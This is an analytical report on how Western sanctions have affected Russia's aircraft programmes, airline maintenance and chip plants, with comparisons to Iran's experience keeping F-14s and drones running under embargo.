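The all-Russian Superjet needs replacements for about 40 foreign systems, including the landing gear, avionics and fire protection. Such a project runs late because every system must be ready before it can finish. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 40 will be ready is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. In 2023 officials said they had replaced about 40 systems, but The Insider points out that in 2025 the manufacturer was still describing the same number as work in progress.

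The Superjet has nevertheless moved forward. Its Russian engine, the PD-8, has a type certificate (the regulator's approval of the design), and the factory delivered the first two production engines in August 2026 (Mironov (2026), *Для SJ-100 поставлены первые два серийных ПД-8*). In October, Rosaviatsia approved ten more of the aircraft's components in one batch, AEX.RU reported. The regulator hopes to certify the whole aircraft in early 2027 (Karpenko (2026), *Импортозамещенный SJ-100 может быть сертифицирован в I квартале 2027 года*). Rostec now promises the first deliveries, originally promised for 2023, in the second half of 2027.

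The first production MC-21 flew in the summer of 2026 (The Moscow Times, *First Production Model of Russia’s MC-21 Jet Completes Maiden Flight*, 2026). Aeroflot expects eight in the last quarter of 2027 and ten more in 2028 (Ilyukhin, *«Аэрофлот» получит первые самолеты МС-21 в конце 2027 года*, 2026). But in June the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, postponed certification by a year, to the end of 2027, which leaves almost no time for further delay before the first deliveries are due (Lenta.ru, *Завершение сертификации российского самолета перенесли на год*, 2026).

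Russian engines, composites and other parts also added about 6 tonnes to the aircraft and cut its range from 5,100 km to 3,830 km, according to Chapple in *Russia's 'Make Or Break' Airliner Approaches Production Amid Sanctions And Shortages*. At that range it could not fly non-stop from Moscow to Irkutsk, where it is built. The Insider put the range at 2,800 km in 2025. Yakovlev, the manufacturer, plans a shorter version with fewer seats and a range of about 5,000 km. When managers told President Putin this in July 2026, he replied that "it should clearly be more", RFE/RL reported.

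An audit by consultants from Sberbank and Gazprom Neft put production costs at least 30 per cent above the original estimate, according to the analysis website Re: Russia. The Russian government plans to charge passengers 500 roubles per domestic flight and 1,000 per international flight from 2027 to help pay for leasing and operating 258 Russian-built aircraft (Euronews, *Russia plans ticket surcharge to bankroll struggling aircraft industry*, 2026).

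Sanctions are only one cause of the delays. Stolyarov and Marrow also blame high interest rates. Military orders have taken up component makers' capacity, and the army has drawn skilled workers away from factories. But the loss of Western parts is what forced the redesign of two aircraft that were already in or near production.

United Aircraft Corporation, the Rostec company that builds the airliners, now plans about 570 by 2035, compared with 609 by 2030 in the 2022 programme. The total is similar, but the airlines need aircraft sooner. In Rosaviatsia's worst-case forecast from October 2025, 109 foreign aircraft leave service within five years. Eighteen MC-21s by the end of 2028 would replace about a sixth of them, and the first 14 of the 90 aircraft in Aeroflot's second order are due only from 2029 (RIA Novosti's *Первые поставки самолетов МС-21 начнут с 2029 года, сообщил Алиханов* (2026)).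 Kirill Zhirikhin, who worked on MC-21 tests until 2022, also expects limited production (Roslyakov's *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (2026)).

### Imported tools, materials and electronics

A country that makes a part at home can still depend on imported machine tools, materials and electronic components to produce it. In August 2026 Russia's industry ministry claimed that Russia was the only country to make all its own aircraft components, RIA Novosti reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with outsiders' findings.

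Videos from Russian aircraft factories show machine tools from Germany, Japan, the United States and China, according to Salisbury. By 2024 Russia was reportedly looking in China for second-hand high-end machines, some of them decades old. Buying new Chinese machines only partly solves the supply problem. Eight Chinese companies showed 12 computer-controlled models at a Russian trade fair that year, but many had German or Japanese controllers. The price per kilogram of machine tool attachments from China also rose by 350 per cent between early 2021 and 2024, although part of the increase may be because Russia was buying better ones.

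Russia has a similar problem with electronics. A Ukrainian study in March 2024 examined 2,000 foreign components, allegedly from six types of Russian military aircraft, and traced 64 per cent of them to American companies. Russia could in principle make more of its own chips, but its chip plants also rely on foreign machines. This is one reason it is trying to build its own lithography tools.

Some of this dependence is a matter of convenience. Even the An-2, a Soviet biplane from the 1940s, reportedly needs imported engine parts, and Salisbury suggests that manufacturers sometimes import parts that are easy to buy so that they can concentrate on harder ones. Russia may therefore be able to make some of the foreign parts in its aircraft, but doing so would take factory time and skilled workers away from other work.

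### Missiles, drones and the case for self-sufficiency

Optimists argue that an embargo eventually makes a country stronger, because its factories get guaranteed customers and its engineers have to learn. Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, has said that the 2014 sanctions gave Russia time to prepare for those of 2022. The PD-8 engine and the MC-21's PD-14 partly support this view. The PD-14 took about ten years to develop and received Russian certification in 2018.

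Iran is the optimists' best example. It bought its first Scud missiles from Libya and North Korea in the 1980s, and in October 2024 it fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. In 2022 it began supplying Russia with Shahed-136 attack drones, which Russia now builds itself. Salisbury cites Ukrainian sources that counted 8,060 Iranian-designed Shaheds fired at Ukraine by September 2024.

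But these industries took decades to build, with foreign help, and still use foreign parts. Investigators have found many Western components in the wreckage of Iranian drones. Iran had bought some of these components on the black market only months before it sent the drones to Russia.

Parts for drones and missiles can also wear out much sooner and fail much more often than parts for aircraft that carry people. Iran seems to have reverse-engineered the Shahed-136's engine from a small German piston engine, the Limbach L550, but the copy only has to run once, for several hours. An airliner's engine often runs for more than 10,000 hours between overhauls. Ukrainian authorities alleged that half of the North Korean missiles Russia fired had failed, yet Ukrainian intelligence expected Russia to receive another 150. If one drone in ten can fail, about 30 successful tests are enough to show that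 a design is acceptable, but an airline needs far stronger evidence.

Iran's record with crewed aircraft is much weaker. It assembled a small Ukrainian-designed airliner, the IrAn-140, and grounded the type after a crash killed about 40 people in 2014. It never built a fighter comparable to the F-14, and in 2023 an Iranian official said Iran had arranged to buy Su-35s from Russia.

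## Technicians, manuals, software and inspections

Iran and Russia also lost trained people, current manuals, software and access to foreign workshops, which they could not take from donor aircraft or ship through Dubai. Sources disagree about whether a shortage of skilled people grounded more of Iran's aircraft than a shortage of parts.

### Parts or people in Iran

Iran tried to keep about 60 F-14s operational early in the war, but only 25 by 1986. Smithsonian magazine attributes the decline to intensive flying and too few qualified maintenance staff, "not the lack of spare parts". In September 1984 the CIA said restrictions on American parts played a "key role", but it also blamed poor maintenance. It attributed the grounding of more than 150 fighters to "improper maintenance or a shortage of parts" and did not estimate how many aircraft each cause had grounded.

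Both explanations can be largely true, because losing skilled staff also creates a shortage of parts. A good technician may be able to mend a failed radar transmitter, but if that technician has left, the air force needs another transmitter. A shortage of parts also adds to the mechanics' work when they have to take parts from other aircraft.

Intensive flying requires labour as well as parts. At 50 hours of maintenance per flying hour, keeping one F-14 on patrol around the clock for a year would take 438,000 hours of work. If each mechanic worked 1,500 hours a year, the patrol would need about 290 mechanics.

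At first, Iran's main problem in keeping its F-14s flying was probably a lack of people and organization. In September 1980 it returned about a dozen of them to service within days, presumably using parts it already had. By 1984 its mechanics had nearly exhausted the parts on donor aircraft, and missing parts must have mattered much more.

The magazine's claim that a lack of parts was not to blame at all is less convincing. The CIA found that F-14 parts were almost impossible to buy and listed radar components among the worst shortages. The magazine itself reports that Iran ran out of batteries for the F-14's Phoenix missiles and repaired some of the missiles with parts stolen from the US Navy.

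### Foreign technicians and sabotage

Iran hired foreigners to replace some of the Americans. In 1984 about 120 foreign technicians, including Filipinos and Koreans, were doing or supervising the difficult maintenance. Technicians from at least one West European country were helping with the F-4s and F-5s. Many air forces flew these types, so Iran could look for experienced mechanics in several countries, but almost everyone outside Iran who had worked on an F-14 was American. Even with the foreigners' help, the CIA saw little progress in maintenance.

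Iran also forced some of its own technicians, known as homafars, to stay in the air force because it could not replace their skills. Others reportedly stayed because civilian jobs were scarce. The air force usually replaced men killed or wounded in the first two years of the war with people the government considered religiously suitable, rather than with the most competent candidates.

Relying on resentful technicians to maintain aircraft was risky. The homafars had been rivals of the pilots since before the revolution, and the CIA blamed much of the sabotage on this rivalry. Besides the F-5 crash and the F-14 emergency landings, pilots complained of failing engines and radars, landing gear problems and weapons that misfired. Some were so worried that they asked to be excused from flying for medical reasons. Poor maintenance could have caused many of these faults, so it is unclear how much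 of the damage was deliberate.

An Iranian officer told Smithsonian magazine that departing American technicians had also sabotaged 16 of the 284 Phoenix missiles that Iran had received. Iran later repaired all 16.

Overhauling an F-4 had come to take twice as long as before the war, and the CIA's March 1984 report does not explain why. A shortage of either parts or skilled workers could have caused the delay.

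The F-5 depended less on central workshops. While F-4s piled up at Iran Aircraft Industries, the only F-5 there was a fuselage that had not moved for over two years. According to the CIA, Iran had owned the F-5 longer than any of its other fighters, and the F-5 bases had their own maintenance facilities and probably enough qualified people to run them. The F-5 is also small, with much simpler electronics than the F-14.

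But only a quarter of the surviving F-5s were operational by July 1984, so local expertise was not enough to keep most of them flying. The F-5s' absence from the central workshops could also mean they were not getting deep overhauls.

### Heavy inspections of Russian airliners

Airliners need maintenance on a fixed schedule, even if nothing breaks. The two largest jobs are the C-check, a thorough inspection that airlines typically carry out about every two years, and the D-check, in which mechanics take the aircraft almost completely apart. A C-check lasts about a month, according to Re: Russia. An engineer interviewed for The Insider's *We were flying with paper maps* said that a D-check is due every 12 years.

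Before 2022 Russian airlines tended to send their foreign aircraft to the United States and Europe for repair, according to ch-aviation's *Belavia gains Russian AMO certification*. Some also went to Turkey. Russia had workshops of its own, but airlines relied on foreign ones for components too. In 2021, for example, Aeroflot signed a long-term repair contract with a Hong Kong company, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. The Russian government complained in *Report of an Infraction of the Chicago Convention* (2022), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, that European and North American workshops had refused to honour their maintenance agreements after the invasion.

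About 170 Russian aircraft were due for C-checks and 55 for D-checks in 2022, followed by 159 and 85 in 2023. Russia's regulator, Rosaviatsia, responded by letting more companies do the work. Within a month of the invasion, it cleared Rossiya, previously allowed to maintain only Superjets, to do routine work on Boeings and Airbuses, according to Interfax's *Russian regulator clears Rossiya Airlines to carry out Boeing, Airbus aircraft maintenance* (2022). A permit does not give mechanics experience, but some companies already had it. The charter airline Azur Air had been authorized to service Boeing 767s for four years when it received wider approval in 2022, according to FlightGlobal.

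A Boeing 737 pilot told The Insider that by 2025 large centres in Moscow, St Petersburg and Arkhangelsk could do every kind of maintenance except engine repair. The pilot had also heard rumours that specialists from Western airlines visited unofficially to give advice.

Aeroflot also sent an Airbus A330 to the Iranian airline Mahan Air for a C-check in April 2023. It was the first time since the invasion that a Russian airline had sent an airliner abroad for repair. The aircraft returned 11 months later, according to Aviation Week's *Aeroflot Airbus A330 Returns From C Check In Iran*. An aircraft that flies for two years between month-long C-checks is available 96 per cent of the time. If each check takes 11 months, availability falls to 69 per cent.

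An expert told Novaya Gazeta Europe that Iranian mechanics could not work with the electronics in Russia's newer aircraft. Iran's airliners were 28 years old on average, and Russia's were less than 15. However, A330s were the oldest widebodies in Aeroflot's fleet, and Mahan flew the closely related A340, so unfamiliarity probably wasn't the only reason for the delay in repairing Aeroflot's A330. RBC-Ukraine's *Aeroflot aircraft fails to return from repair* reported that Aeroflot's chief executive was unhappy with how long the work took. The airline still sent a second A330 in November 2023, before the first had come back, which suggests it had few better options.

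Slow repairs also increase the number of spare parts an airline needs. Before the sanctions, repairing the fuel control unit of an A320 engine took 20 days. By early 2023 it took 120, according to ch-aviation's *Russian airlines appeal for looser MRO rules*. Russian airlines expected to repair 349 of these units in 2023 and 2024, or about 175 a year. The average number in repair at any time is

repairs per year × days per repair ÷ 365

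which gives about 10 units at the old speed and 57 at the new one. Airlines would need 47 or 48 more units to keep the same number of engines running, even if no more units failed than before.

### Manuals, warnings and navigation data

Boeing and Airbus supply their manuals online. In the spring of 2022, their systems stopped returning maintenance information for aircraft with Russian registrations, according to the Ukrainian news site Rubryka. An expert quoted there said that without current documents "you can't even change the light bulb". The problem was mainly legal, since old manuals still explain such simple jobs, and Russia soon changed the law. A decree that May dropped the requirements for manufacturers' documents on parts, software updates and the latest navigation databases, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Regulators’ Obligations for Compliance and Safety in an Era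 of Sanctions* (2023).

An aircraft's structural repair manual covers damage only up to certain limits. For more serious damage, an airline normally asks the manufacturer how to repair the aircraft, but sanctions prohibit the manufacturer from answering either the airline or Rosaviatsia, the Russian regulator. The Flight Safety Foundation considers Rosaviatsia competent to approve repairs, but thinks it would still need the manufacturer's support.

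Russian airlines still have some access to safety warnings. EU sanctions prohibit companies from sending Russian customers manuals, service bulletins or even safety information about a design, according to *FAQ n.136160*, a guidance page from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. But anyone can read airworthiness directives, the orders regulators issue to correct dangerous faults, on EASA's website. A directive often refers to the manufacturer's bulletin for the detailed instructions, so a Russian airline may know that it has to inspect a part without having the approved method. A bulletin may also be the only warning of a less serious fault.

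Navigation data was easier to replace, at least in part. Russian airlines had relied on the American supplier Jeppesen and the German supplier Lido. The 737 pilot told The Insider that deliveries continued for about a month after Boeing and Airbus left, and that crews then carried a huge suitcase of paper charts. Russian tablet apps appeared six months to a year later. The pilot considered them crude at first but functional by 2025. But a former pilot said that charts from Aeroflot's new supplier had many errors, including in airport approach procedures.

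The databases in the aircraft's own computers seem to have been a bigger problem. According to the engineer, airlines could previously fly with an expired database for only ten days, but by 2025 the databases had been out of date for three years. These accounts are hard to check because The Insider changed the names of everyone it interviewed.

In July 2025 hackers erased most of Aeroflot's databases, including records of where parts came from and how much of their service life remained. Staff tried to reconstruct the records from handwritten logs. The embargo probably made recovery harder, because Aeroflot could not ask the manufacturers for help and had bought many of the parts through intermediaries.

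### Why the effects appear late

An aircraft that had a D-check in January 2022 would not need another until 2034. If an airline spreads these checks evenly, about a twelfth of its fleet is due each year. Russia's schedule fits this pattern, since 140 of its 817 foreign-made airliners, or 17 per cent, were due for D-checks in 2022 and 2023. At that rate, only about 40 per cent of the fleet would have come due by the end of 2026. In the first years of the sanctions, most of these airliners were therefore still benefiting from heavy inspections done with full vendor support.

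C-checks are due sooner, so most of the fleet would have needed one by early 2024. Airframes take much longer to reach their limits. In February 2026 Ural Airlines announced a programme to keep its A320s flying beyond 96,000 hours, which an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would reach after 32 years. The airline planned to start taking aircraft apart for inspection and repair that autumn, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Ural Airlines to Extend Airbus A320 Lifespan Amid Parts Shortages* (2026). Its engineers will need to know where cracks are likely to form in a very old A320, and Airbus has far more of that information than any single airline.

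### Looser rules and hidden risk

In early 2023 Russian airlines asked regulators for a procedure to extend the time between inspections in exceptional cases. Marat Tereshchenko, an adviser at Aeroflot, said each extension would be a one-off, supported by evidence that safety would not suffer. Airlines with full vendor support also get extensions, so the request was not unreasonable. But a source at another airline said that longer intervals for individual components would make more aircraft available, which gives airlines a reason to ask for extensions even when the evidence is weak.

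Suppose a crack takes six years to grow from the smallest size an inspector can detect to a dangerous one, and each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If the airline inspects every three years, it has two chances to find the crack, and the probability of missing it both times is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If it inspects every six years, it has one chance, and the probability of missing the crack is 10 per cent. The longer interval keeps the aircraft out of the workshop more of the time but makes a missed crack ten times as likely. Fleet statistics would not show this added risk unless a crack caused a failure.

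Airlines can also keep aircraft flying by tolerating more defects. Every airliner has a minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be broken when it takes off. The engineer told The Insider that Aeroflot had rewritten its internal documents to allow many faults that would previously have grounded an aircraft. The airline was short of brakes, so it told pilots to brake gently and exit the runway at the far end, which reduces brake wear but leaves less room to stop if the runway is slippery.

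Some defects may never reach the records. Aeroflot had been telling staff since the spring of 2022 not to write down defects, so that the rules would not force it to ground the aircraft, according to an investigation by the Russian outlet Proekt that The Moscow Times (2023) reported. A technical specialist at Aeroflot said that other airlines were doing the same. Leaving defects unrecorded hides risk from regulators and deprives airlines of fault data, which they need more without the manufacturer's warnings.

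Sources disagree about whether airlines skip heavy inspections. The engineer said maintenance teams had kept to the schedule. The BlackSeaNews report *Russia's Civil Aviation in 2025*, by a Ukrainian group that wants stronger sanctions, claims that Russian companies backdate, falsify or omit some C- and D-checks. Its main example, Angara Airlines, flew old Soviet-designed aircraft, so that case is weak evidence of how airlines maintain Boeings and Airbuses.

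Better evidence comes from Russia's transport inspectorate. Its aviation chief, Vladimir Kovalsky, said in February 2026 that inspectors had found falsified maintenance records and repairs by unauthorized organizations. Between 2023 and 2025 they had suspended more than 480 aircraft, about half the fleet, until airlines corrected the violations. Inspectors were evidently still willing to ground aircraft, but Kovalsky also said that the standard for what counted as an acceptable violation was falling. An official count of airworthy aircraft can therefore stay high partly because the standard has dropped.

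## Russian chip plants after the 2022 sanctions

It is much harder to find out how Russian chip plants have coped without their foreign suppliers than how the airlines have. Anyone can check on a flight-tracking website whether an Airbus is flying, but chipmaking tools run out of public view, so the evidence about Russia's comes mainly from customs records, company plans and a criminal trial in the Netherlands.

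### Mikron and Angstrem-T before 2022

When a trade magazine visited Mikron's fab in 2018, nearly all the equipment was foreign, and the company had bought it new from the manufacturers, according to Kovalevsky's *Путешествие к центру микроэлектроники* (2018). The fab processed about 1,000 silicon wafers a month, each 200 mm across. A wafer went through some 300 operations over three to four months. Most of the chips were made on a 180-nanometre (nm) process and went into products such as transport cards, bank cards and passports. Mikron also had a 90 nm process, which it used for chips including Russia's Elbrus processors.

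Chip generations were once named for the rough size of a chip's smallest features, but the names of newer generations are only labels. The 180 nm generation was new in about 1999 and the 90 nm generation in about 2004. AMD used a 90 nm process for its Athlon 64 X2 desktop processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts for decades old ASML chip*. Chips from these older generations are still good enough for bank cards, sensors, motor controllers and many weapons. The most advanced chips of 2026, at 2 nm, are ten generations past 90 nm and have more than a hundred times as many transistors in the same area.

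Angstrem-T, also in Zelenograd, planned to make 130 nm and 90 nm chips. In the late 2000s it bought complete production lines from AMD's Dresden plant, according to The Insider's *Wafer rush*. By 2018 it had installed 330 imported machines, but only 150 were running. It had lost vendor support at least four years before Mikron did. The manufacturers' staff had maintained the machines until the United States imposed sanctions after the annexation of Crimea, and the plant then had to look elsewhere for support. Its representatives told journalists in 2018 that "there is an Asian market," in a report that Kyiv Post quotes.

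Angstrem-T went bankrupt in 2019. Losing vendor support can't have helped, but its debts would probably have bankrupted it anyway. The project had begun with an €815 million loan, and total claims grew to €1.3 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026).

Sanctions shut down another plant, Crocus Nano Electronics, much more directly. Its 65 nm process was more advanced than Mikron's, but it could carry out only half of the production steps and depended on foreign suppliers for the rest. Skilled mechanics and spare parts could not have replaced those suppliers. The Insider reports that the company went out of business when they stopped working with it.

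### What Trouw found

In September 2024 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that parts for ASML's PAS 5500, a family of lithography tools launched in 1991, were still reaching Russia. Trouw had Russian customs documents showing that small Russian importers obtained such parts at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times. Most of the suppliers were Chinese.

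The newspaper Trouw reported that Russian firms had bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines from Chinese sellers, according to Sterling's Reuters story *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*. Reuters could not verify the findings. The Russian firms declined to comment, and the sellers could not be traced. ASML told Reuters that it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years, did not deal with Russian distributors and had sold few tools there even before the sanctions. Trouw's report and ASML's statement can both be true, because Chinese traders could have bought the parts second-hand.

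AK Mikrotech, a Russian importer of ASML equipment, probably stopped importing it after coming under Western sanctions in July 2023, according to KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Trouw's records run to the end of that year, so other importers had presumably taken over, as happened in the aircraft parts trade.

In October 2024, Dutch ministers told parliament that they could not confirm the number of deliveries but that the general picture was familiar to them (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024)). They refused to say how many ASML tools Russia had, because a company's past exports are confidential.

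The Insider reported that five ASML tools were operating at Mikron and three other Russian organizations as of 2022, which is the best public figure available. ASML told the outlet that these machines were 15 to 20 years old. The true total may be higher, since journalists also reported an ASML tool at Angstrem-T in 2018, though it may have been idle by 2022.

If all 170 deliveries were for those five tools, each tool received something about every three weeks. Russian firms are unlikely to have bought so many parts for machines that never ran. But accounts of Trouw's work differ on whether 170 refers to parts or shipments, and a delivery could have contained anything from a few screws to a laser. It is also hard to tell whether heavy buying means the tools were busy or kept breaking down, since either would require a lot of parts.

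Photomasks, the glass plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of a chip, are a better sign of production because a plant orders new ones mainly when it has a new design to make. The Insider found that almost $3.5 million worth of masks for ASML tools passed through Russian customs in 2023, so someone was evidently printing chips or preparing to. Masks last for many wafers, though, so the number of chips cannot be determined from the spending.

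Trouw also concluded that Russia had most likely used an ASML machine to make chips that Ukrainians found in Russian drones, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024). In *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, the trade journalist van Gerven (2024) thought there was little direct evidence of this. The Dutch ministers believed that Russia's arms industry still relied almost entirely on imported components, partly because engineers certify a weapon with specific chips that are hard to copy exactly.

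Mikron chips found in missile wreckage are poor evidence about the state of the company's 90 nm line. *JOINT-STOCK COMPANY MIKRON*, a page from Ukrainian military intelligence (GUR), lists about a dozen types in Iskander and Kh-101 missiles. Many are simple logic chips of a kind first made in the 1970s, which a plant could produce without any ASML tool.

### Why the PAS 5500 is an easy case

A PAS 5500 is about as easy to keep running under embargo as any modern lithography tool. ASML no longer builds it, but most are still in use, according to Sterling. ASML sells refurbished ones, still makes spare parts for accredited owners and plans to support the tool until 2035. Independent firms also dismantle, repair and resell machines of this age. The market for its parts is therefore more like that for Boeing 737 parts than that for F-14 parts.

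Demand for old tools is also strong. More than 20 projects for 200 mm fabs were due to start up worldwide between 2024 and 2027, most of them for older generations of chip, according to *Перспективы развития рынка микроэлектроники в РФ на горизонте до 2030 г* (2025), a study by the Russian consultancy Strategy Partners. Russian buyers have to compete with these fabs, which probably raises prices. But this demand also gives dealers in China and elsewhere a reason to stock the parts.

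Mikron's engineers had run their tools for years before the sanctions, when the manufacturers could still train them. Kyiv Post argues that Mikron must nevertheless employ a foreign specialist, because only giants such as TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, can train their own specialists. The newspaper gives no direct evidence, and Iran's airlines and air force eventually trained many of their own mechanics.

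The highest-resolution PAS 5500 models print 90 nm features with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. No Russian plant is known to have an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tool, so Mikron's experience cannot show how long one would keep running without ASML's support. It also reveals little about newer DUV tools, because far fewer second-hand parts are in circulation for them.

### German Aksenov's files

At least one engineer in the Netherlands illegally sent chipmaking documents to Russia. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison. It convicted him of computer intrusion and providing technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025).

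Between January 2023 and August 2024, Aksenov used Signal, Telegram and Google Drive to share files with a contact in Russia about setting up chip production lines. A lawyer quoted in WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025) believed it was the first Dutch case of its kind. The authorities learned of the file sharing only because the companies noticed unauthorized access to their systems. Other engineers may have sent similar files undetected.

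The court acquitted Aksenov of taking USB sticks to Russia, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary. Prosecutors had alleged that he used them to carry files to Moscow for Russia's Federal Security Service. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) went further than the verdict by describing the recipient of the files as Russian intelligence. The court also gave Aksenov a shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted because they lacked evidence of payment. Aksenov said he had kept the files for his own professional use. Leaked Russian records show that he worked for Mikron and its research institute in 2016, The Insider reports.

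Investigators reportedly found he had obtained 105 internal ASML documents and 88 files related to TSMC. The files did not include complete blueprints for a chipmaking tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian spy infiltrates ASML and NXP to steal technical data*.

The court rejected the argument that the files were out of date, because old information can still be valuable to a country with much less expertise. This is reasonable, especially for old machines. ASML stopped building PAS 5500 machines years ago, so a manual from that time is still largely correct. With the right documents, engineers can look up a fault code, follow the steps for aligning a lens or work out which machines a production line needs, instead of spending what might be months on trial and error.

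Documents are much less useful for the final adjustments. A process recipe lists settings such as temperature, gas flow and exposure time, but two machines of the same model rarely give identical results. Engineers have to run test wafers, measure them and change the settings until the results are right, which requires working measuring instruments. If a tool failed in a way the manual did not cover, Aksenov's contact could at best ask Aksenov for help.

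### Russian-made lithography tools

In May 2024 Vasily Shpak, a deputy industry minister, announced that Russia had built its own lithography tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool*. The tool can print 350 nm features, which were the leading edge in the mid-1990s. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) developed it with Planar, a Belarusian company.

The tool improves on earlier local machines by exposing an area of 22 by 22 mm at a time, up from 3.2 by 3.2 mm, according to www1.ru's *With a resolution of 350 nm* (2025). Covering a 200 mm wafer takes about 65 exposures per layer, plus a few at the edges, compared with about 3,000 using the smaller field.

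ZNTC signed the first supply contract for the tool in September 2025 with a company in the Element group, which also includes Mikron (www1.ru (2025)). By April 2026 ZNTC had put the tool on general sale, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). ZNTC has tested it at a production site, but none of these announcements mentions a plant using one to make chips for sale.

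Even a reliable 350 nm tool would be of limited use to Russia's main plants. Mikron and the chipmaker Angstrem (a separate company from Angstrem-T) work at 250 to 90 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*, so the new machine could print only their coarser layers, which are usually the ones above the transistors. If it printed a third of a chip's layers, the ASML tools would have a third less work and would wear out more slowly.

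ZNTC's next tool is supposed to print 130 nm features, which would be far more useful but is also much harder to achieve. The smallest feature a lithography tool can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the technique and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In a single exposure, k can't go below 0.25. ZNTC has not published the wavelength of its first tool, but older 350 nm tools used light of 365 nm. With that light and an aperture of 0.6, a k of about 0.58 is enough to print 350 nm features, which is fairly easy. To print 130 nm features with the same light, even a better lens with an aperture of 0.75 would require a k of 0.27, very close to the limit. ZNTC will therefore almost certainly need a laser with a shorter wavelength, along with new lenses and coatings to suit it. With 193 nm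 light, k could be a comfortable 0.5.

In March 2025 ZNTC planned to finish developing the 130 nm tool by 2026, and it now expects to start production in 2027. Plants could probably use it in 2027 or 2028, according to heise online's *Chip production*. The government's roadmap called for domestic production at 90 nm by the end of 2025, 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030, so the programme is well behind. Russia also needs machines for steps other than lithography. Strategy Partners counted about 55 Russian projects to develop chipmaking equipment and expected them to produce industrial versions between 2025 and 2029.

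### How much the plants produce

Mikron is still operating and investing. It had 1,705 jobs in 2024 and opened two new production lines that year, according to Technopolis Moscow, the economic zone where it is based. But these lines put finished chips into plastic packages and card modules, so they don't show that the company is processing more wafers.

The available figures for wafers measure different things:

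| Year | Plant | Wafers a month (200 mm) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mikron | 1,000 | Actual production |
| 2022 | Mikron | About 3,000 | Capacity, implied by its plan to double it |
| 2025 | Mikron | 6,000 | Planned capacity |
| 2025 | All Russian plants | About 8,800 | Capacity |

Mikron's plan to double capacity dates from April 2022. The company wanted 10 billion roubles for it and intended to buy used equipment, according to ICT.Moscow's *Mikron Plans to Increase Production of Silicon Wafers for Chips by 2025* (2022). It is unclear whether this happened. Strategy Partners put Russia's national capacity at 106,000 wafers a year. Some individual TSMC fabs process over 100,000 wafers a month, and each wafer has more than twice the area of a Russian one, so one of these fabs could match Russia's annual capacity in about two weeks.

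None of the figures after 2018 is a count of finished wafers. The Insider reports that Mikron makes 4 billion chips a year, but it gives no source, and the number is hard to believe. At 3,000 wafers a month, Mikron would have to get about 111,000 chips from each wafer. Each chip would measure less than 0.3 square millimetres, which is possible for the simplest electronic tags but far too small for a bank card or passport chip.

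The figures also leave out yield, the share of chips that work. If each of the 300 operations on a wafer ruined one chip in a thousand, 74 per cent of the chips would survive. If worn or badly adjusted machines ruined three in a thousand, only 41 per cent would. In the second case the plant would use just as many wafers and probably more spare parts, so customs records could show the same imports or more, even though the plant made little more than half as many working chips.

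Other evidence suggests the plants were reasonably busy, at least until 2024. Epiel, a company that prepares wafers for several Russian chip plants and shares premises with Mikron, imported $2.2 million worth of wafers in 2023, according to The Insider. At an assumed average price of $50 each, that would be about 3,700 wafers a month, enough for a plant of Mikron's size. But one of Epiel's main suppliers, in Taiwan, says it sells Epiel only test wafers, which engineers use to check their machines.

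Strategy Partners describes Russian plants as heavily loaded. It estimates that Russian companies' sales of chips and similar components rose 19 per cent, from 79 billion roubles in 2023 to 94 billion in 2024. Higher prices could explain part of that increase, and some Russian companies have their chips made abroad. Still, sales would probably not have grown that fast if the country's main fabs had been failing.

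Angstrem has done worse. Its profit from sales fell from 846 million roubles in 2024 to 16.5 million in 2025, according to The Moscow Times. (The newspaper calls Angstrem Russia's largest chipmaker in its headline, but Mikron is usually described that way.) Revenue was 4.1 billion roubles in 2025, down from about 5 billion in 2024 if the newspaper's comparison is right. The company is in bankruptcy proceedings, and a court-approved rescue plan includes closing unprofitable production lines.

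Angstrem's financial trouble is weak evidence that its machines are wearing out, because its debts would put it in trouble even if its equipment worked perfectly. The company guaranteed the loan for the failed Angstrem-T project and still has 236.3 billion roubles of liabilities, more than 50 times its annual revenue. It blamed its 2025 net loss mainly on a debt connected with a failed bank.

Russia has found it harder to move to newer generations of chips than to keep its old processes running. Mikron had made trial chips at 65 nm by 2018. In 2024 it was still producing at 180 to 90 nm, and the government's target for mass production at 65 nm was 2028, according to www1.ru's *«Микрон» может начать производство микрочипов топологии 65 нм* (2024). If Mikron meets that target, it will have taken at least ten years to get from trial chips to mass production at 65 nm, a generation that was new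 in about 2006.

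## What chipmaking tools need to keep running

A plant that makes AI chips depends on much newer machines than Mikron's. The newer machines use up parts faster, and the newest have hardly any second-hand market.

To build a chip, a plant repeats the same cycle dozens of times. A deposition tool adds a thin film to the wafer, a lithography tool prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating on top, and an etch tool removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines clean, polish and measure the wafers in between. Most of this equipment runs day and night, perhaps 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

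### Etch and deposition tools

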